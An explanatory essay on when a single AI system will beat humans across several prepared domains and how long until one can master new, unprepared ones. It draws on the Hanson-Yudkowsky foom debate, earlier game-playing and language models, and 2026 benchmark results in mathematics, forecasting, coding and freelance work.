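# When AI will beat humans in several domains at once, and how long until it can master new ones

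## The two thresholds and the interval between them

Cross-domain AI is a single AI system that outperforms people in several domains its developers trained or prepared it for. Dynamic-domain AI is a system that can learn to outperform people in a domain nobody prepared it for. A domain is a field of tasks with its own knowledge, rules and standard of success, such as chess, contract law or protein design. Researchers disagree about when each kind of system will arrive, and they disagree more about the gap between the two arrivals, which could be months, years or decades.

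The gap matters in practice because it gives outsiders some warning. While only cross-domain AI exists, developers have to choose the next field and prepare a system for it. Dynamic-domain AI removes most of that warning, because people get at best a short head start in a brand-new field.

A system that beats experienced lawyers at contract work, professional programmers at coding and grandmasters at chess is a cross-domain AI. It might then be given a board game invented last week, which has no recorded games or strategy guide and which a few dozen keen players have only just started playing. If the system beats the best of them after a similar amount of play, and can do the same with other new games and new trades, it is a dynamic-domain AI. One success would prove little, since the game might resemble chess.

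A new trade is harder for an AI system to master than a new game. Suppose an insurer starts to cover a risk that nobody has insured before and needs the claims settled. The system cannot practice by playing against itself overnight, as it could with a game, and it may learn only months later, from an appeal or a lawsuit, that it settled a claim badly.

Whether a system counts as able to master new domains also depends on who does the preparation. If the developer's engineers spend a month building a simulator of the board game and then run the system through ten million practice games, the engineers have done the work of adding the domain, and the system is still only cross-domain. The system gets the credit if it writes the simulator and organises its own practice, though it is debatable whether it should be allowed ten million games.

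T1 is the date of the first cross-domain AI, T2 is the date of the first dynamic-domain AI, and the interval is T2 − T1. S(d, e) is a system's skill in domain d after an amount of experience e, and H(d) is the skill of the people it competes with. At T1, some system has S(d, e) > H(d) for several domains that its developers prepared it for, with no limit on e. At T2, some system has S(d, e) > H(d) for domains that its developers did not prepare it for, with e limited to a budget b. The interval depends heavily on b, since a generous budget brings T2 closer to T1, while one as small as a person's own experience may make T2 much later. The interval is very unlikely to be negative, because a system that can master new domains on demand will soon have mastered several.

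So T1 depends on how many skills a system has, and T2 on how fast it gains new ones. If a developer needs three months to prepare its system for each domain, the system will cover forty domains after ten years, but it may still be a novice at the week-old game. It would do better only through transfer, which is improvement in one domain from training in another.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, bases a definition of intelligence on this difference. It equates a system's intelligence with how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its practice and the difficulty of the generalisation. If two learners have the same starting knowledge and the same practice on tasks they could not foresee, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Chollet controls for knowledge and practice because unlimited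 practice or built-in knowledge can produce high skill at any number of tasks with almost no power to generalise. On that view, scores in law, coding and chess are weak evidence of how well a system would do at the new game. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it, which is all that T2 requires.

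However, if preparing a system for a new domain took a day and needed no human engineers, the developer would effectively have a dynamic-domain AI. Much of the dispute over the interval is about whether, and how soon, preparation could become that fast and automated.

### How current systems learn

The leading systems are built around large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set most of these weights in pretraining, when the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and each error leads to small adjustments in the weights. The resulting model has some knowledge of nearly everything that people have written about at length, but none of a game invented after the text was collected.

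The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works most easily on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically and cheaply, such as writing a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. Developers turn these tasks into training environments, which are simulations where a model practises by trial and error and is scored automatically. A coding environment might contain a faulty program and a set of hidden tests. Contract law is harder to train this way because no quick test can show that a clause will survive a dispute.

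After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can still learn from the prompt, the text it receives with a request. If a user pastes in the rules of the new game and twenty annotated matches, it will play better than it would have without them. But the next session starts from the same weights, so what the model learned is lost unless something outside it has stored it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing AI against human abilities, notes that many current systems learn only in training or from the prompt. It says a robust system should also gain and retain skills over time. This is called continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience gained after training, while the system is in use.

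A harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act, can fill part of the gap. For instance, it can save the model's notes on the board game and feed them back the next morning. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists agent scaffolding (roughly another name for a harness) among four drivers of progress that have all kept working. The others are pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which is extra computation used while the model answers a problem.

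Current systems have two weaknesses that bear directly on T2. The first is poor data efficiency, meaning that they need a lot of experience to reach a given level of skill. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which argues for a stage between narrow and general AI, says that on most tasks they need several orders of magnitude more experience than a person does. The second is forgetting. The same paper says that systems trained on one task after another typically lose the earlier ones, and that the known remedies are partial. A dynamic-domain AI would be much less useful if learning the board game made it lose its skill in contract law.

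### Where published definitions fall

Most published definitions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. The best-known scale, from Google DeepMind's position paper *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sorts systems on a grid by performance and generality. Performance is measured in percentiles of adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English.

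| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4 Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
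| 5 Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every use. They add that acquiring this ability may speed up progress to the next level, which is a slight reason to expect fast progress after T2.

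The law, coding and chess system does not fit well on this grid. Its three domains are a scoped set, which makes it narrow, yet it clearly differs from a chess program. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rank generality in five levels by the breadth of tasks a system masters, up to the full suite of human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, reports their criticism that the earlier grid treats generality as binary. A scale of breadth suits cross-domain AI well but is a worse guide to T2, because a developer could move a system far up the scale by preparing it for one domain after another.

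Definitions of AGI have long differed on whether it must be able to learn new domains. As Burnell and colleagues recount, the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* included learning to solve problems unknown when the system was created. OpenAI's charter doesn't mention such learning and defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The essay *general intelligence* is closer to the older definition, describing an AGI as able to learn even domains "it had no inkling of when it was switched on". It contrasts this with the Go program AlphaGo, which could not win by waking its opponent with a prank call the night before, because it could learn nothing about telephones or sleep. The essay also distinguishes wide learning from human-level performance, since a mind weaker than a person's might still learn very widely. Such a system would fall short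 of T2 only because it would not outperform humans.

Some recent frameworks measure learning separately from other abilities. Burnell and colleagues make it one of ten faculties, distinct from memory, reasoning and problem solving, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) has an entry for the ability to continually learn new information. These frameworks can show that a system is excellent at nearly everything but poor at learning, which roughly describes a cross-domain AI that has not reached T2. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* makes almost the same distinction. Its "expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks at expert level, while "full" AGI must also acquire new skills and apply its ability in new domains.

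Two further milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as marking roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists at nearly every cognitive task. Learning a new skill is a cognitive task, so TED-AI also equals or beats them at that.

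The tests for a SAR and a TED-AI are stricter than their names suggest. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a SAR must match, in research taste, a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The SAR must do this with 1% of the company's computing power, and must also be able to take over all the coding with 5%. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, a TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them at once with half the country's AI computing power.

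Neither milestone coincides with T1 or T2. SAR concerns a single domain, AI research, and a system could beat people at law, coding and chess without reaching it. A SAR matters for the interval because it might set off software-only acceleration, a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI software while computing power and outside data stay roughly fixed, and that loop might produce better learners. TED-AI is closer to T2, but its job test covers only jobs that already exist. A developer could in principle spend the three months preparing a system for exactly those jobs and pass, even if the system would do badly at a job invented soon afterwards.

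### Choices that move the dates

The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Framing the same question differently moved answers by ten to fifteen years. Part of the longer gap between 2047 and 2116 reflects the time businesses need to adopt a technology. T1 and T2 exclude adoption and mark when the first system has the ability, as Morris and colleagues also recommend. Forecasters would still disagree even with agreed definitions, since Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

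The most important choice in defining T1 is probably which humans the system has to beat. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Few people in such a sample have ever drafted a contract, so a system could outscore 99% of them at it and still do worse than an ordinary solicitor. The grid's skilled adults set a higher bar, and top experts set a higher one still. The choice is stranger for T2, because a week-old domain has no experts. The fair comparison is with capable people who have also had a week to learn the domain, and they will keep improving with more time.

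T1 also depends on how many domains are required and what counts as one system. AI Impacts' *capabilities of sota ai*, a list of notable AI abilities, records that in 2017 AlphaZero passed the best humans at chess, shogi and Go after less than eight hours of training on each. If three board games and one shared algorithm are enough, T1 came in 2017. But AlphaZero used a separately trained network for each game, so someone who requires a single set of weights would count three narrow systems. If tools count as part of the system, a language model that passes every chess position to a chess engine beats grandmasters, even if it plays poorly on its own. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, and they want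 the human competitors to have the same tools.

Uneven ability also complicates the breadth requirement for T1. A system can be far above humans at some tasks and below them at others that look similar or easier, which researchers often call jaggedness. It might beat humans on nine tenths of contract work and miss something obvious in the rest. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably below 100%, but don't specify a figure.

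How to measure practice is the choice that matters most for T2. AlphaZero trained for only eight hours, but in that time it played millions of games, far more than any person could in a lifetime. It therefore learned very quickly if practice is measured in hours, but very slowly if it is measured in games. The two measures give opposite results for a new board game but nearly the same result for the new insurance trade, because running a thousand copies of the system does not create a thousand times as many claims to learn from.

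It is also unclear how new a domain has to be to count towards T2. The essay *general intelligence* gives driving a red car after learning on blue ones as an example of a domain that is barely new, and much of the disagreement it describes is about which domains are that similar despite looking different. A chess variant with one altered piece should not count and a trade with unfamiliar goals and evidence should, but there is no agreed way to measure novelty for the cases in between.

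Requiring physical work can delay both dates. Morris and colleagues don't require it, since robots lag behind software, but they treat it as adding to generality. Others have wanted to include it, and one test that Morris and colleagues discuss has a machine cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Such a requirement would delay T2 even with better robots, because a machine learning to cook in a real kitchen has to wait for water to boil.

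## What earlier machine-learning systems were taken to show, 2008 to 2024

The dispute over the interval began well before any system came near either threshold. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or hours, an event they called "foom". They debated again in person in 2011, and the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Much of it concerns self-improvement, but the two also disagreed about what makes a mind general, which bears directly on the interval.

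### A few insights or a lot of content

Yudkowsky thought that generality comes from a mind's design, and that the AI of 2008 was a small number of deep insights away from a design as general as the human one. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a retrospective on the debate, reports that he put the number at about ten and perhaps as low as one or two. His main evidence was that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans outcompete every other animal in almost any setting. He inferred that a change of design had made humans capable in many fields at once.

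Hanson gave most of the credit to content, meaning the knowledge, methods and habits that people have built up since they first had language. He argued that ordinary people would outcompete a group of humans with better-designed brains living alone in a forest, because ordinary people can draw on the rest of civilisation. He accepted that big insights exist but thought that they were rare, and that most useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

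If Yudkowsky was right, T2 could follow T1 very quickly, since the missing insight would open new domains all at once. Hanson's view implied that developers would have to add content field by field, so T1 could come long before T2. Yudkowsky said a program could beat people at chess in an inhuman, specialised way, but he doubted that one could match them at biology research without also being able to learn many other jobs. He compared such a program to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. On this view, a developer who tried to build an expert lawyer one skill at a time would get stuck until the system could learn other trades too.

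Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to build an AI by hand-entering facts about the world into a database. Hanson found it promising. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, and that with enough hand-coded knowledge they would start to read and learn for themselves. So the content view had its own route to T2, in which an AI gains the ability to learn after it has been given a great deal of knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing all the English words in an AI system with meaningless strings and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc could do only a little arithmetic and logic.

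### Systems that learned games

Over the next fourteen years, four systems became standard examples in this argument. They differ in what carried over from one domain to the next.

| System | Domains | Shared between domains | Separate for each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Atari agent (2015) | 49 video games | Network design, learning algorithm, settings | Weights, learned from scratch |
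| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | Network design, learning algorithm | Rules, weights |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Tasks in text | One set of weights | Instructions or a few examples in the prompt |
| Gato (2022) | 604 tasks | One set of weights | Training data for each task |

The Atari agent learned from the pixels on the screen and the score. It scored more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, although nobody had told it the rules. But DeepMind wiped the weights before each game, so the same method produced 49 separate players, each trained on one game, and skill at one game didn't help with the next. Each player needed about 38 days' worth of play, whereas the human tester had practised each game for about two hours.

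In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. It became superhuman in three days and beat every earlier version of AlphaGo, including those that had studied human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program got stronger when DeepMind discarded the Go knowledge players had accumulated over centuries, whereas Hanson, as Yudkowsky understood him, thought the need for such knowledge would prevent rapid gains across many domains at once. The program was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two, and it came from a single laboratory without a market of specialist suppliers. Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond any human in about two years, without the kind of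 self-improvement Yudkowsky had argued about in 2008.

Hanson replied on 22 October that AlphaGo Zero, as one more narrow success, was very little evidence. Computers had long sorted lists and fitted regressions far better than people, using simple methods that work in many fields, and those tools had not brought general AI close. He wrote that engineers solve most problems by combining many simple tools, and that the main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries, but conceded that neither view was easy to prove wrong. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind, especially evidence of important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates.

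Hanson had the stronger argument on T2. AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself because DeepMind had given it the exact rules of Go, but the insurer with a new kind of claim has no such rules. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and noted that people also had the rules of Go, yet took centuries to learn the game. He suggested writing down the fallback position, that the real world contains vital facts which even a very fast learner cannot pick up quickly, and then watching for evidence against it. That was a fair challenge, and the dispute over the interval is still largely about whether that position is true.

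AlphaZero followed in December and made Hanson's "one more tool" view harder to defend, at least for board games, because the same tool now worked on three of them. Adding another such game took little more than supplying the rules and running thousands of specialised chips for some hours. This was an early case in which preparing a system for a new task became fast and mostly automatic, though only for tasks that can be simulated perfectly.

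### Two arguments from 2017 and 2018

Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* took a different approach, starting from research on how people become experts. In this account, experts have many mental representations, which are learned patterns they use to judge what matters in a situation, what to expect next and what to do. In one case he describes, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the kitchen fire was too hot and too quiet and barely reacted to water. The floor collapsed just after they left, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He had sensed that something was wrong by comparing the scene with the fires he knew.

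People build these patterns through practice, but only if they get feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of professions in which weather forecasters, chess masters and insurance analysts performed well, while court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts did badly. Forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts get a different problem each time and may never find out. Some fields are also too chaotic for anyone to learn much from practice.

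Sotala then asked whether an AI could acquire such patterns faster than people do. Some people learn much faster than others from the same experience, and the differences seem to go with working memory and attention. Researchers might be able to improve the AI counterparts of both. Human brains also face limits, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that neurons use, that have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. It would therefore be a coincidence if the returns to intelligence began to fall off sharply just at the human level. Chess students improve most by predicting a grandmaster's moves and working out what they missed, but this is too tiring to keep up for long. An AI with enough computing power could study all its experience that way, so it might need less data than a person as well as less time.

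One objection to rapid mastery was that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala answered that a learner can also get feedback from records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents, and an AI could test its predictions about people against the many conversations on the internet. He concluded only that nobody could rule out rapid mastery.

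The answer works well for T1, because the domains that developers prepare a system for usually have archives. It is much weaker for T2, because a new game or trade has none. Sotala pointed out that an AI can simulate chess perfectly but can simulate people only as well as it already understands them. For new domains that an AI cannot simulate well, his case therefore depends on learning from very little data, which he argued was plausible but could not demonstrate.

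A year later, Tobias Baumann (2018) put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2% in *Thoughts on short timelines*. He reasoned that if AGI were that close, ground-breaking results should be arriving all the time, but he had seen nothing since March 2016 comparable to AlphaGo's win over the champion Lee Sedol. He also thought a sudden jump unlikely, because AI could hardly speed up its own development much before it was highly intelligent, and well-funded technologies such as cars and computer memory had mostly improved smoothly. He rejected the idea that ignorance justifies a figure like 10%. Anyone who gave AGI 10% on those grounds, he argued, would have to give the same to advanced nanotechnology, nuclear catastrophe and financial collapse, and would soon be nearly certain that something extraordinary was about to happen.

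Unusually for this literature, Baumann gave an example in advance of a result that would count as ground-breaking, which was a system that plays many board or video games well after training on only one. AlphaZero didn't qualify, since it learned each game from scratch. A commenter on the post added a test of data efficiency, in which a system would have to learn an Atari game in roughly as many tries as a person needs. Another expected AI to pass every narrow benchmark that people could define precisely, and thought it likely to pass those for high-school mathematics and convincing news prose within a decade. The first commenter didn't necessarily disagree, but thought the hardest part of AGI might be coordinating many specialised skills, which those benchmarks would not measure.

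### One network for many tasks

Users could add a task to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020, by typing a few examples into the prompt instead of retraining the model. Given some English words with their French translations, for example, it would continue the pattern. It could also unscramble words, do sums and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition.

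This was the first of the four systems to look at all like a learner of new domains, but it was well below expert level at most tasks and kept nothing once the prompt was gone. Given examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right but only about a tenth of five-digit ones, so it had not learned a reliable method of adding. OpenAI's researchers said they could not tell whether the model learned a task from the examples or recognised one it had already met in training. The difference matters for T2 because a model that only recognises tasks will fail in a domain that didn't exist when its training ended.

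Yudkowsky later said that Hanson's view left no room for a system like GPT-3, since Hanson had expected developers to train many separate domains that did not generalise. He also said he had pointed out in the debate that people design cars without any part of the brain devoted to car design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the text did not find that argument. GPT-3 fits both views to some extent. Its design was simple and worked across many fields, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but it was useful only after absorbing an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's. It also loosely resembles what Lenat had hoped for, a system that can learn new things because it already knows so much, except that it got its knowledge by reading.

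DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single set of weights for far more varied tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding a conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It had only about 1.2 billion weights, partly because it had to run fast enough to control the robot. Some people who expected AGI to arrive soon found it striking that such a small model could handle 604 tasks at all, and thought a larger one would do much better.

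However, Gato beat humans at few of its tasks, and reached half of an expert's score on about 450 of them. It also learned mostly by imitation. For the games and many of the control tasks, DeepMind recorded specialised agents that had already mastered the tasks and trained Gato to predict their next actions. Gato showed that one network can retain many skills, which supports an early T1, but it provided little evidence about T2 because people had prepared examples of nearly everything it could do.

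### What later events settled

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions in the debate that had become testable by 2023 and put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which contributed nothing to the leading systems. He was badly wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a mind of roughly human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but progress over the following decade depended on more and more hardware. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread between projects. By 2023 most leading systems used one type of network, the transformer, and a better transformer helped with speech, images and text alike. This makes it easier to prepare systems for new domains, so it probably brings T1 closer whichever man was right about generality.

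The retrospective calls the evidence on the value of human content mixed and leans slightly towards Hanson. AlphaGo Zero needed no human content, but DeepMind's StarCraft II agent started by imitating human players, and GPT-4's training drew on a large share of everything people have written. The retrospective also wrongly lists OpenAI's Dota 2 agent as dependent on human data. The agent learned through self-play from random weights, although engineers designed its rewards by hand. Yudkowsky's claim about biology research and toasters went unscored because there was too little good evidence. This prediction is the most relevant to the interval, and only the expert-level results of 2025 and 2026 began to test it.

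Baumann's ten-year forecast runs until late 2028 and is still open, but parts of his reasoning now look weak. He doubted that more money could speed up progress by orders of magnitude, and mentioned arguments that a slump in AI was coming. Instead, investment and computing power grew enormously, and AI systems passed the benchmarks in the comments on his post within a few years. His own example held up better, since by the end of 2024 no system had clearly learned to play many games well from training on one.

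The commenter's Atari test gave a different result. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero learned Atari games from about two hours of play each and scored higher on average than human testers. In a written conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that autumn, Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, contradicted Christiano's expectation that progress would be fairly smooth. But EfficientZero still started from scratch on every game, which shows that data efficiency can improve a great deal without any transfer of learning between games.

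Sotala's suggestion about mathematics held up well. He had suggested that a theorem prover, which can check whether steps are valid, might become superhuman if a learning system supplied the intuition about which steps are worth taking. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model, AlphaZero's learning algorithm and a proof checker, and together with a geometry program it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI has since gone far beyond competition problems. Language models also supported his claim that a system could learn a lot about people from records alone. His suggestion that AI might learn from less data than people need was still largely untested in 2024. The closest test was EfficientZero, which played video games that gave it a score within seconds.

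## Whether one system already beats humans in several domains

Most superhuman systems before 2025 did one kind of task, such as playing Go or predicting protein shapes. The strongest models of late 2026 are general-purpose, and each can prove theorems, repair software and fill in a tax form with the same weights. T1 has passed if one of these models beats people in several of the fields its developers trained it for. The evidence is very strong in mathematics, good in forecasting and much harder to interpret in ordinary paid work.

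### Mathematics

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down, producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). No mathematician had published a solution, which makes the comparison with humans unusually simple. However, credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from an approach that others had already found promising.

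One famous result is also weak evidence of how often AI succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list four warnings from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: the news covers successes but not failures, the cost is often undisclosed, skilled users may have steered the search, and part of a solution may already have been in the literature.

A fixed set of problems avoids most of these difficulties. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Most of the writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each did a few weeks of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check. The best score at first was about 5%,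 and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

That took fourteen months. henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives FrontierMath Tier 4 scores of 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra also solved the only problem that had defeated every earlier model. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. The difference matters because the automatic check covers only the final answer, so a model can sometimes get credit without understanding the problem.

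Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI helped fund the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. That access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved 18% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and half of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld.

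Nobody has published a human score for Tier 4, but Epoch AI has published one for the easier tiers. Its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model far weaker than Astra, solved 22%. After allowing for gaps in the teams' expertise and for the mix of problems, Epoch AI estimated a fair human baseline of roughly 30–50%.

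The contest probably understated human ability, because the teams had about twelve minutes per problem and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Even so, no mathematician works in all the fields Tier 4 covers, so Astra would almost certainly beat any individual over the whole set. On each individual problem, though, it has only matched the problem's author, who already had a solution.

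Unsolved problems are a better test of whether AI has passed the best mathematicians. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős for their importance and difficulty. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then tried larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra's total rose to five. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in all.

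Two out of 68 is far below 97.6%, but Bloom chose only problems that nobody had solved, so mathematicians' score on the same list was zero. Writing proofs in Lean also adds a great deal of work. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Astra is therefore ahead of every mathematician on a few hard problems, but it is nowhere near solving such problems on request.

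### Forecasting

Forecasting allows a very fair comparison because people and machines answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. No AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, until September 2026, when AI systems took first and second place, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

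Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are usually language models connected to software that searches the news. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) calls this a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap was about as small in the spring of 2026, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

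These results put AI well ahead of ordinary forecasters and about level with the best. They don't show whether the best single bot beats the best single professional, because averaging ten forecasts cancels out some individual mistakes, which tends to make a team better than most of its members. The contest also doesn't test whether AI can work out which questions a client should be asking, as a professional analyst often has to, because Metaculus supplies the questions.

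### Programming and short office tasks

In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether AI-written changes are good enough to merge into real open-source projects. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 49.1%, against 42.8% for Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, so the gap between them may overstate the difference in ability. But more effort doesn't always help, as Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting below it.

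No human score on FrontierCode has been published, so nobody can say whether 49.1% is better or worse than a typical professional's score. Maintainers also reject many changes from experienced programmers, particularly those who don't know the project. Cost is easier to compare. Fable averaged $6.72 per task at one of its cheaper settings, which would buy a few minutes of a programmer's time.

Short office tasks have a better human baseline. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Patwardhan and colleagues that found AI close to human parity in 2025 on tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. Models have improved a lot since then, so the best ones are probably ahead of a typical professional on these tasks. But each task is only part of a job, and somebody has already decided what it should contain. Mazeika and colleagues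 built their own test because results on partial tasks couldn't show whether AI could complete a whole project.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already been paid to do. Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. They left out physical labour, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also left out projects that require dealing with other people, and some work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming.

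They then bought samples of past work from freelancers, who averaged more than 2,300 hours of paid work on the platform. The final projects cover 23 categories and include architecture, 3D modelling, video, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

An AI agent gets the written brief and the same input files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and pass it if it is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. They don't use a detailed checklist, because in early trials an AI's work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

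In October 2025 the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by mid-2026, about twice the next model's score. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, and both Astra and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21%.

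A score of 41.3% is closer to human level than it sounds, because a second freelancer wouldn't match the first one every time either. Mazeika and colleagues also rate agents on an Elo scale, the system used for chess players. They fix the human work at 1,000 points, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If an agent equals or beats the human work with probability p, its rating is

1,000 + 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

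This gives about 364 points for the best agent of October 2025, 713 for Fable 5 and 939 for Fable 5.2. On this scale, an agent matches the freelancers when it passes half the projects. This threshold slightly favors AI, since a tie counts as a pass. But the freelancers were experienced and may have sold the researchers work they were proud of, so an ordinary freelancer might well pass fewer than half.

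The table compares the best AI results with two human standards. It doesn't assume that the same model achieved them all.

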